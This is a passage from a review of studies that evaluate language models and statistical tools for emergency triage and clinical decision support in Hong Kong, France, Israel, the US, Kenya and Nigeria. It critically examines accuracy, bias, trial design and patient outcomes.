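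Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that a model's scores varied widely between sets of cases. With a plain prompt, weighted kappa was 0.92 on teaching cases from the official ESI handbook, 0.60 on Korean records whose levels experts had reviewed, and 0.56 on US records with the nurses' original levels. Better labels may explain some of the higher scores, but the handbook cases also contain fuller descriptions, and the model may have seen the handbook in training.

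Lee and colleagues then added 40 similar past cases to the prompt, which raised the score on the US records to 0.65. Because the score measures agreement with the recorded triage level, it can't show whether the model became better at triage or better at predicting what nurses at that hospital write down, including their mistakes.

Wong and Wong evaluated a tool against two other standards: the consensus of experts who saw only the information available at triage, and the patients' later outcomes.

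### Guidelines, similar cases and a harm index in Hong Kong

Wong and Wong built a triage system around DeepSeek-V3. It summarizes the nurse's note, then selects up to two relevant sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines, predicts which specialty will see the patient, and searches 3,000 past visits for similar cases in the same age group and specialty. The model proposes three triage levels, one from a general risk assessment, one from the guidelines and one from the past cases. It then settles on a single level and gives its reasons. This takes about a minute per patient.

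The test covered 236 visits to one hospital in 2023. Two experienced nurses rated each patient without seeing the original triage level, and a third settled their disagreements. Measured against these ratings, the full system had a weighted kappa of 0.90 and an accuracy of 80%. DeepSeek-V3 alone, without the lookups, had a kappa of 0.80 and an accuracy of 54%. Most of the improvement came from less over-triage. When Wong and Wong grouped the levels into three bands, DeepSeek-V3 alone over-triaged 68 patients and the full system over-triaged 30. Under-triage was rare with both.

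Even the plain model's kappa of 0.80 in Hong Kong is far above the 0.467 that a later version of DeepSeek scored in Thessaloniki. The two studies used different prompts, notes and reference standards, and the Hong Kong sample included extra patients from the rare triage levels, which tends to raise kappa. A hospital therefore can't use a published kappa to predict its own.

For the outcome-based scoring, Wong and Wong divided the 226 patients with follow-up data into three groups by how their illness developed. The harm index then gives points for each kind of mistake:

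| Mistake | Points each | Nurses' original triage | DeepSeek-V3 alone | DeepSeek-V3 with lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening course, placed in levels 4–5 (of 13 patients) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Admission or substantial treatment, placed in levels 4–5 (of 117) | 2 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Milder course, placed in levels 1–3 (of 96) | 1 | 18 | 30 | 19 |
| Total points | | 44 | 46 | 31 |
| Harm index (points per 100 patients) | | 19.5 | 20.4 | 13.7 |

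The direction of the triage errors is more useful to a hospital than kappa. The plain model left fewer sick patients in the slow queue than the nurses did, but it put many patients in the fast queue who didn't need to be there.

The full system's lead over the nurses could easily be due to chance, since it did better than they did on 14 patients and worse on 8 (*p* = 0.29). The evidence that it recognized more of the seriously ill is stronger. Of the 130 patients in the first two groups, it placed 124 in levels 1 to 3, while the nurses placed 117 there (*p* = 0.02). It over-triaged all eight patients on whom it did worse.

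The ranking also depends on the weights. If the middle kind of mistake carried 3 penalty points instead of 2, the plain model would score 54, better than the nurses' 57, and the full system would still lead with 37. No mistake received the 5-point penalty. The index also adds no penalty points for placing a patient with a life-threatening illness in level 3, where the target wait is 30 minutes.

Outcomes are also an imperfect standard. A person with a severe allergic reaction may need an injection within minutes and go home that evening, so a study that scored triage by hospital admission would count the case as mild. The original triage level also affects the outcome, because a patient assigned to level 2 gets treated sooner. Sepsis alerts create the same problem when they prevent the event they predict.

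Narang and colleagues point out that admission depends partly on a hospital's habits. In their data, the clinicians' ESI levels identified the child who was later admitted in 91% of pairs, compared with 85% for GPT-5-mini. The model did at least as well as ESI at identifying children who spent longer in intensive care or died within 30 days, though only 217 pairs included a death. These comparisons slightly favor ESI because every pair contained two different ESI levels, which ruled out ties.

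Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. In four studies of adults, AI tools ranked patients well by their risk of critical illness or deterioration, with a pooled AUROC of 0.87. Ashour and El-Banna estimate that, per 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses but 45 to 120 more false escalations. They projected these figures from assumed thresholds, and they conclude that good ranking does not establish that patients do better.

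### The 1% of visits in the Lille study

A careful reference standard is of limited use if the test patients are unusual. Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, compared three models at a hospital in Lille, France. The models needed a transcript of the conversation between nurse and patient, and fewer than ten nurses volunteered to record theirs. The analysis included 657 (0.9%) of the 73,236 visits over seven months.

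These patients resembled the others in age and sex. The nurses had rated them slightly less urgent on average, yet more of them went on to a hospital ward (15.5% compared with 12.3%). Lansiaux and colleagues suspect that recording was easier during less chaotic moments. The study probably missed the hours when the department was overwhelmed, which is when a triage tool would be most useful. Only four of the 657 patients were at the most urgent level, far too few to show whether a model would recognize someone close to death.

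The best model combined FlauBERT, a small French language model, with a set of decision trees. Its answers matched the consensus of three senior physicians in 90% of cases. But Lansiaux and colleagues acknowledge severe overfitting, meaning the model had largely memorized its training cases. It was perfectly accurate on those cases and about 50% accurate on the rest.

The researchers trained the model on 526 cases and held back 131. A model that got all the training cases and half the held-back cases right would be right on 90% of the 657, so the headline figure may include the training cases. If it does, 50% is the better estimate for new patients, even if they are as calm as the patients in this study.

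### Bias by sex, race, age and reputation

Nedos and colleagues cite studies in which triage staff often assigned less urgent levels to Black and Hispanic patients than to white patients. A model trained on recorded triage levels could copy this pattern, and one trained without them could still have other biases.

Researchers look for such biases by changing one detail in a case and leaving everything else the same. Lee and colleagues wrote 12 versions of each patient's record, covering two sexes and six racial groups, and ran the 2,280 cases through seven models. The models' ratings differed by sex, and the difference was larger in some racial groups than in others, which a hospital could miss if it checked sex and race separately.

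The method assumes that a patient's sex should not affect the triage level. No ESI rule makes the level depend on sex, but Lee and colleagues accept that sex can sometimes be a legitimate reason for a different level. For example, lower abdominal pain in a young woman could be an ectopic pregnancy. The models they tested are also several generations old.

Indirect clues can also introduce bias. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) describes tests of 32 such clues, each in a positive and a negative version, and reports discriminatory behavior in triage.

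These tests show that a model changed its answer, but not whether the new answer was worse. A study in npj Digital Medicine by Philip Jarrett, Andrew Jamieson and others at UT Southwestern Medical Center compared the models' answers with patients' outcomes. The researchers paired real patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). They asked several models whom to see first, then added a detail to the summary of the patient who would get worse and asked again. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

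According to Alexander, describing a patient as a heavy user of the emergency department switched the model's choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These are the highest rates for any model and hospital, so typical rates were lower. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

The researchers added the label only to the patient who got worse, so a model that reacted to it could only do worse on the test. In real waiting rooms, some frequent visitors may be less ill than they look on paper, and a model that took this into account would sometimes be right. Comparing wordings avoids this problem. The team expressed the same idea in neutral terms (such as "an established patient with multiple chronic conditions") and in stigmatizing ones, and the stigmatizing version lowered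 scores more every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The stigmatizing wording added no information about the patient's health, so this part of the effect is hard to defend.

A hospital could remove such phrases from notes before giving them to a model. It could also repeat the experiment on its own past patients' records, which the UT Southwestern team recommends because the results varied so much between models.

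Age made the biggest difference in the children's study. When an infant was sicker than an adolescent, GPT-5-mini picked the right child 89% of the time. When the adolescent was sicker, it was right 52% of the time, barely above chance. Clinicians also tend to over-triage young children, which biases the recorded levels in the same direction. Narang and colleagues point out that the model's true preference for younger children may be stronger than these figures suggest.

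### A live trial of SHAKED in Haifa

Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel, is one of the few hospitals to have tested a language-model system, SHAKED, in live emergency care. According to *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), from AFORAM, the hospital's American supporters' organization, SHAKED reads the patient's history, symptoms and test results, suggests diagnoses and treatments, helps doctors decide who needs a scan first, and warns them about patients who looked well at triage but may deteriorate.

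AFORAM also describes some successes. In one case, a 13-year-old boy came in with muscle pain, and SHAKED flagged dangerously low potassium based on his blood tests. Such cases show what the system can do, but a hospital is unlikely to publicize cases where a warning was wrong or the doctors had already noticed the problem.

According to Syfrah's copy of the trial registration (NCT06902675), the team planned to measure how the system affected physicians' diagnostic accuracy and how useful physicians found it, and to compare its recommendations with past patients' outcomes.

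*Nature Medicine* published the trial in August 2026. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that it covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency units, one with SHAKED and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. The median or average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077).

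The accuracy result is good, but with a sample of 100, the true rate of inappropriate outputs could be as high as about 5%. "Appropriate" is also a modest standard. For example, advice to order an ECG for a man with chest pain is appropriate, but any emergency doctor would have ordered one anyway.

The safety result covers fewer patients than it seems to. If the units were about the same size, roughly 570 patients were in the unit with SHAKED, and physicians used it for only some of them. Even with no adverse events among 570 patients, the true rate could be about one in 190.

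Physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, much as voluntary ratings fell in Brussels. Use also fell during each shift, with the odds that a physician would open SHAKED dropping by 28% for every extra hour on duty. At that rate, a physician with a 68% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 36% chance four hours later.

Yesil attributes the overall decline to fatigue. Fatigue may explain the pattern within a shift, though the later hours could also have been busier. It can't easily explain a fall from one week to the next, because every week contains a similar mix of early and late hours. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learned which cases were worth the effort. Their odds of using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing which cases to use it for.

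Low use also makes the results on patient flow hard to interpret. If physicians opened SHAKED for half the patients in its unit, the average effect across the unit would be half the effect on those patients. A modest benefit could easily go undetected in a trial this small.

SHAKED's developers claim much larger effects than the trial found. In Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), they say that after six months of use it had cut the time needed to admit a patient by one hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The article gives no comparison group for either figure. The trial, which had one, found no difference in length of stay and a much smaller, uncertain change in consultation time. Time to admission is a different measure from total stay, so the trial doesn't directly contradict the first claim.

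### A statistical triage tool at three hospitals

Random forests were more common than language models in the emergency department studies that Saleem and colleagues reviewed. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues published a live study of one statistical tool in NEJM AI that was more than a hundred times the size of SHAKED's. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues used data from that study in 2026 to estimate the tool's financial value in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*.

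The tool uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known medical problems and means of arrival. Models trained for each site predict the chance of three events: critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. If the chance of critical care or surgery is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with the reasons in plain language, and the nurse makes the decision.

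The study compared the 180 days before the launch with 180 days afterwards at three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system. The share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The shift matters because many hospitals send patients in levels 4 and 5 to a fast-track area, while those in level 3 often wait longest. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool.

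A change in triage levels does not show that the nurses became more accurate. They could have correctly moved patients to the fast track or under-triaged more of them. To tell which, researchers would have to compare, before and after the launch, how many patients in levels 4 and 5 later needed intensive care or emergency surgery. Levin and colleagues leave patient outcomes to the original paper, so their figures on patient flow can't show whether accuracy improved.

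The before-and-after design is a bigger problem for the claims about patient flow. The sites launched between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still changing how many people came to emergency departments and why. Each period lasted about half a year, so the before and after periods at any one site probably fell in different seasons. Staggered launches and statistical adjustment help, but the study had only three sites.

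Visits rose by 9.6% after the launch, and Levin and colleagues say that shorter stays made room for the extra patients. If a department is always full, cutting stays by 5% makes room for about 5% more visits. But multiplying visits by the median stay suggests that total patient hours in the departments rose by roughly 3%, with no extra space or staff. At least some of the increase in visits therefore probably came from higher demand.

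Revenue rose by $15.4 million. Levin and colleagues calculate that $12.6 million of this was extra margin if most of a hospital's costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if costs rise with every visit. Both estimates assume that the tool brought in the extra visits.

Six of the eight authors have commercial ties to the tool or its seller. Johns Hopkins University developed the technology and licensed it to Radiometer, part of the Danaher Corporation, which funded the financial analysis. Levin and Jeremiah Hinson work for Danaher and are entitled to royalties. Two others worked for Danaher companies, and Taylor and Rohit Sangal report research funding from another Danaher company. These ties are a good reason to want a randomized trial by people with no financial stake in the tool, though they don't make the results wrong.

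For language models, the most useful lesson may be about workflow. Nurses saw the recommendation on a screen they were already using, when they had to choose a triage level, while physicians at Rambam had to decide for each patient whether to open SHAKED. The two tools differed in so many other ways that this comparison proves little, but a hospital could easily test the effect of workflow by showing the same output both ways.

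The study does not show that a language model would shorten stays. The Yale tool bases its recommendations on estimated risks at each hospital, and the hospital can check those estimates and move the thresholds. A language model that reads a note and picks a triage level provides no risk estimate unless the hospital builds and tests one.

Stays at the three hospitals became shorter as nurses moved patients from level 3 to levels 4 and 5, but a language model could have the opposite effect. All seven models in Thessaloniki tended to rate patients as more urgent, so nurses who followed their advice would send fewer people to the fast track. The lookups in Hong Kong cut over-triage by more than half, which suggests that a hospital could correct much of this tendency before launch. It could then check the mix of levels during a few weeks in silent mode, before the tool affected anyone's wait.

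## Clinic decision support in Kenya and Nigeria: recorded errors and patient outcomes

Outpatient clinics in Kenya and Nigeria also use language models, but to check care plans for errors rather than to triage patients. Their experience is relevant to hospitals because the Kenyan clinics have run a large randomized trial of a language model inside a live record system, and few hospital triage tools have had such a trial. Clinicians who had the tool wrote better notes, but the trial did not clearly show improved outcomes for their patients.

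Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that are open day and night. Most patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes independently after three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda added decision trees to its EHR in 2019 and 2020. Together with other quality work, the decision trees raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But they covered only some common conditions, and clinical officers see patients of every age with almost any complaint.

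### AI Consult on request

In February 2024, Penda added a button called AI Consult. A clinician who clicked it sent the visit's notes, without the patient's name, to one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models and got back comments on diagnosis, tests and treatment. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Korom and colleagues reported use in about 60% of visits, perhaps because they counted a later period or fewer kinds of visit.

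Clinicians mostly asked for advice when a case was unclear, but a clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask for it. Obong'o and colleagues recommend looking for alternatives to a tool that gives advice only on request.

Early on, Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly selected cases and scored the responses from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 of them a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. The last case had too little documentation to score. The team found no harmful advice.

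*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review with less favorable results. Trained physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), including 37 with major safety concerns. If 7.8% of responses contained such recommendations, the probability of finding none among 99 would be about one in 3,000, so chance can't explain the difference. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. They may also have read different kinds of response, because the larger review covered only the longest of the tool's formats, which made up 15% of requests.

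Some of the model's mistakes were specific to the setting. It interpreted "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition". It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

Harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). Clinicians used the tool's advice to remove or reduce only 118 of the 547 risks (22%) in their original notes. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

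A simpler explanation may be that clinicians "followed" the advice by leaving their decisions unchanged. When the researchers rechecked the cases with major concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all the visits reviewed.

User ratings did not reveal these problems. Penda's clinicians rated 31% of responses, a far higher share than users did at Stanford or in Brussels, but 99.5% of their ratings were positive.

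### Green, yellow and red alerts

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs in the background. It sends the notes to GPT-4o whenever a clinician leaves one of the main fields (complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) after typing in it. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action.

| Color | What the clinician sees | Diagnostic errors when this was the final color | Treatment errors when this was the final color |
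|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A check mark | 21% | 34% |
| Yellow | A bell to click or ignore | 35% | 54% |
| Red | A pop-up to acknowledge before continuing | 46% | 68% |

The error rates come from physicians who later reviewed a sample of visits for Korom and colleagues. The colors clearly tracked quality, but the reviewers still found a treatment error in a third of visits with a green check mark. For test orders, the error rate was about 30% whichever color appeared.

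Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Checking after each field gives the clinician time to change the plan, but the model may comment on an unfinished note.

The prompt defines each alert color and gives examples, with no numerical cutoff for red, so Penda adjusts the threshold by rewriting the prompt. It added examples to make sure that missing vital signs caused a red alert, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. It made the rules for patient histories more lenient after the tool raised too many alerts about missing details. These alerts were medically reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required Penda's clinicians to drastically change how they wrote notes.

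Testing also exposed a loop of repeated alerts. Sometimes a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was typing. Dismissing the alert counted as leaving the current field, so the software sent the unfinished text to the model. The model could then return another red alert, and dismissing that one would start the process again. Engineers fixed this by changing the software so that dismissing an alert no longer sent text to the model.

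Other faults appeared only in real clinics. When many clinicians used the tool at once, it responded too slowly to be useful, until engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

Even after these repairs, between 35% and 45% of visits began with at least one red alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, which would mean a pop-up in about two visits every hour. She finds the advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong. Other clinicians complained of alert fatigue. One said the tool gave red alerts for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient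 was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

### The 2025 quality study

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the others it ran in silent mode, so the team could see which alerts they would have received. The study covered 39,849 visits by the headline count. (The two groups in the paper add up to 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits.)

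A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors they found in the group that had it.

| Kind of error | First month | March 1 to April 18 |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer (could be chance) | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer (could be chance) | 13% fewer |

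The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49% of visits, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. The reviewers applied a demanding standard, since they found a treatment error in about half of all visits. They also applied it inconsistently, as two physicians rating the same visit had agreement not much better than chance on whether there was a treatment error (a kappa of 0.22).

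Korom and colleagues attribute the stronger results after February to an active rollout. In the first month, clinicians with the tool often ignored red alerts. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, offered coaching, and showed clinicians how often their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, compared with their peers' visits. The share of visits that ended this way fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't see the alerts. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts improved at first but later got worse again.

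The rollout probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The software also improved, because Penda was still fixing the prompt, the speed and the display of alerts during the first month. The effect on treatment errors changed from 4% to 13%, but this could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.07, calculated from the published intervals).

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with an initial red alert also fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. Some surely did, but clinicians could also have learned what to write to avoid alerts. For example, a clinician who now records a temperature may be examining patients better or only documenting what they always checked.

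OpenAI funded the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten worked at Penda. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these ties could have influenced the results, but a study by people with no stake in the tool would be more persuasive.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

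Staff filed 12 safety reports, which included one death in each group. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after hidden red alerts had recommended closer evaluation of the heart and lungs. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had recommended giving oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alert. Penda judged that following the advice might have prevented both deaths. The first death shows a drawback of silent mode, which is usually considered the safe way to test a tool. A hospital could reduce this risk by having someone outside the treating team watch the hidden alerts for emergencies.

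### A randomized trial with 9,691 patients

Four days after the quality study ended, Penda's clinics began a trial designed to measure patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Agweyu and colleagues report that OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study, and that two authors hold stock options in Penda.

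The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription, and death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and two physicians independently reviewed each possible failure.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, so it suggests about 23% fewer failures with the tool, but the result is compatible with anything from 45% fewer to 8% more.

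NPR reported this as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. The raw count of failures was slightly higher with the tool, which readers could easily miss.

### How adjustment reversed the direction

Without adjustment, the odds ratio is (102/4,591)/(94/4,560), or 1.08. Adjustment can reverse the direction of a result when the two groups attend different clinics and some clinics have more failures than others. Here is an invented example:

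| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 36 of 1,500 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic. But when the clinics are combined, the failure rate is a fifth higher with the tool than without it, because two-thirds of the patients seen with the tool attend the clinic where failures are common. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion.

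The clinics were just as unevenly represented in the real groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. This happened because the researchers randomized clinicians instead of patients, apparently without balancing the groups within each clinic. The paper does not report failures by clinic, so readers can't check how much the imbalance affected the results.

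The adjustment also accounts for differences between clinicians. There were fewer than 200 failures among 103 clinicians, so two or three with unusually many could noticeably raise one group's raw rate. The statistical model attributes part of such a cluster to those clinicians rather than the tool.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but a result that changes direction with adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. In a separate analysis, the estimates favored the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. With about 12 failures per clinic, estimates for single clinics would be very noisy, so the statistical model pulls each one toward the overall average. Agreement among the 14 clinics is therefore weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

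### Better notes and 1,000 red alerts

Six experienced Kenyan family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it.

More specific measures did not show the same improvement. The tool made no clear difference to whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment, whether clinicians found and treated high blood pressure, or whether malnourished children saw a nutritionist. Some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by an average of 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model, but clinicians may have chosen cheaper drugs.

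The physicians then reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 and mostly so in another 424. In 40 they were neutral, and in 42 (4.2%) they considered the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They also judged whether the clinician's response was justified:

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
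| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 (28%) |

In almost a quarter of cases, clinicians did not follow the advice at all. More often they followed part of it, and the reviewers usually thought that was not enough. For example, a clinician might add a missing diagnosis without ordering the test needed to confirm it.

The reviewers may have been too harsh, because they judged from the record. A clinician may have skipped a test because the patient couldn't afford it and not recorded the reason. Reviewing only red alerts also leaves out errors the tool did not detect.

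### Why patients may not have done better

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit because Agweyu and colleagues had planned for the tool to halve the failure rate, which was very optimistic for advice that clinicians were free to ignore. They write that failures were less common than they had expected, but the rate without the tool was 2.0%, and they had planned for 2%.

Detecting a 23% reduction would take roughly 40,000 patients under the trial's other assumptions. Bilal Mateen, one of the authors, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000. He may have been thinking of hospital stays and deaths, which would require a trial of more than 100,000 patients, according to the paper.

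Fourteen days may also be too short to show some benefits. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, where she heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The benefit to that child could be enormous but might not appear in a two-week count of treatment failures.

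The trial also found no improvement in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, which it measured at the visit itself, so short follow-up can't be the whole explanation.

Many of the errors that the tool corrects may have little effect on recovery. Most of the patients had infections, and many common infections clear up without treatment. Removing an unnecessary antibiotic is good practice, but the patient would usually have recovered either way. Patients may even prefer to be given inappropriate medicines. In the quality study, 7.9% of patients who got them sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones.

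The result is probably also partly due to clinicians ignoring the tool's advice. They fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts reviewed in the trial, and Penda added no incentives to use the tool. In the quality study, when Penda was actively promoting the tool, clinicians who had it spent a median of 16 minutes on each visit, compared with 13 for those without it. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The two studies may have measured time differently, but these figures would fit with clinicians paying less attention to the alerts during the trial.

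The control group may also have learned from the tool. If the researchers assigned clinicians to groups afresh for the trial, about half of the control group had probably just spent 11 weeks using AI Consult. Any good habits they picked up would make the tool look less effective. Some control clinicians also had brief access by mistake during the trial, but this affected only 45 visits.

The remaining explanation is that reviewers who see only the record may give a fuller note a higher score even if the patient received much the same care. AI Consult made notes longer, and clinicians could copy its suggestions into them. If so, care improved less than the ratings suggest.

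There is some evidence for this. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits in the quality study, it found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while physicians found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may favor notes that another language model helped shape. However, the physicians also found fewer wrong medicines in the group with the tool, which is harder to attribute to better writing, although they were judging the medicine against a diagnosis and history that the tool had influenced.

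### Three ways to judge the same plans in Nigeria

Having someone else examine the patient is the best way to check whether reviewers are rewarding good notes rather than good care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, whose three-year diploma focuses on outreach and basic care, saw 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, submitted it to a language model through the record system, and revised it after reading the model's feedback.

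A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. Staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms. The physician then compared the worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. Three academic physicians later reviewed the records of 59 patients.

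The health workers liked the feedback. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The other judgments were less consistent:

| Who or what judged the plans | Cases | Original plans at fault | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians (any error) | 450 patients | 64% | 1 point lower (could be chance) |
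| On-site physicians (any error) | The 59 patients also reviewed by academics | 93% | 4 points lower (could be chance) |
| Academic reviewers (any error) | The same 59 patients | 63% | 16 points lower |
| Laboratory tests (wrong treatment for the three conditions) | 1,416 patient-condition pairs | 7.4% | 0.4 points lower (could be chance) |

The academics saw a substantial improvement (16 points) in plans that the on-site physicians thought had barely changed (4 points). With 59 patients, that gap could be partly chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for their disagreement over which plans would do less harm, where the academics strongly favored the revised plans and the on-site physicians slightly favored the originals.

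Most of the disagreement between the academics and the on-site physicians seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often prompted the health workers to do more for these patients, and the academics considered this a much greater benefit than the on-site physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term risks. They also suggest that the on-site physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them.

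The on-site physicians were not neutral judges either, because they estimated how much harm each plan would do compared with their own. A plan that was better than theirs could still lose points. The academics also had more information than the raters in Kenya did, because they could read the on-site physician's notes and every test result.

Laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of either plan, offered little support for the model. The feedback led health workers to add 27 anemia tests, which found one case. About 11% of the patients screened had anemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three. The 15 extra urine tests also found one case.

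The feedback led health workers to drop 31 malaria tests. Thirty would have been negative, so dropping them was a saving, and one would have been positive. In that case, the model's feedback was to confirm a positive test before treating, but the worker deleted the test and left the malaria drug in the plan.

But the tests can't resolve the disagreement about blood pressure, because they covered three other conditions. The study also took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, so there was little room to improve its detection.

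Abaluck and colleagues then had GPT-5 compare each piece of feedback with the on-site physician's plan. The feedback contained almost four suggested changes per patient. About half would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and a third would have moved it further away. The health workers adopted 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones. They barely filtered out bad advice, which is worrying for any tool whose safety depends on a clinician catching it.

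Missing information explains only part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's, the model gave somewhat better advice about tests. It still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

The Nigerian results make it more likely that chart review overstated the improvement in Kenya, but they don't prove it, because the two settings differed. Penda's clinical officers have more clinical training than the health workers in Kano, who would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. AI Consult also commented throughout the visit, when a clinician could still ask another question, while the model in Kano received only a finished plan.

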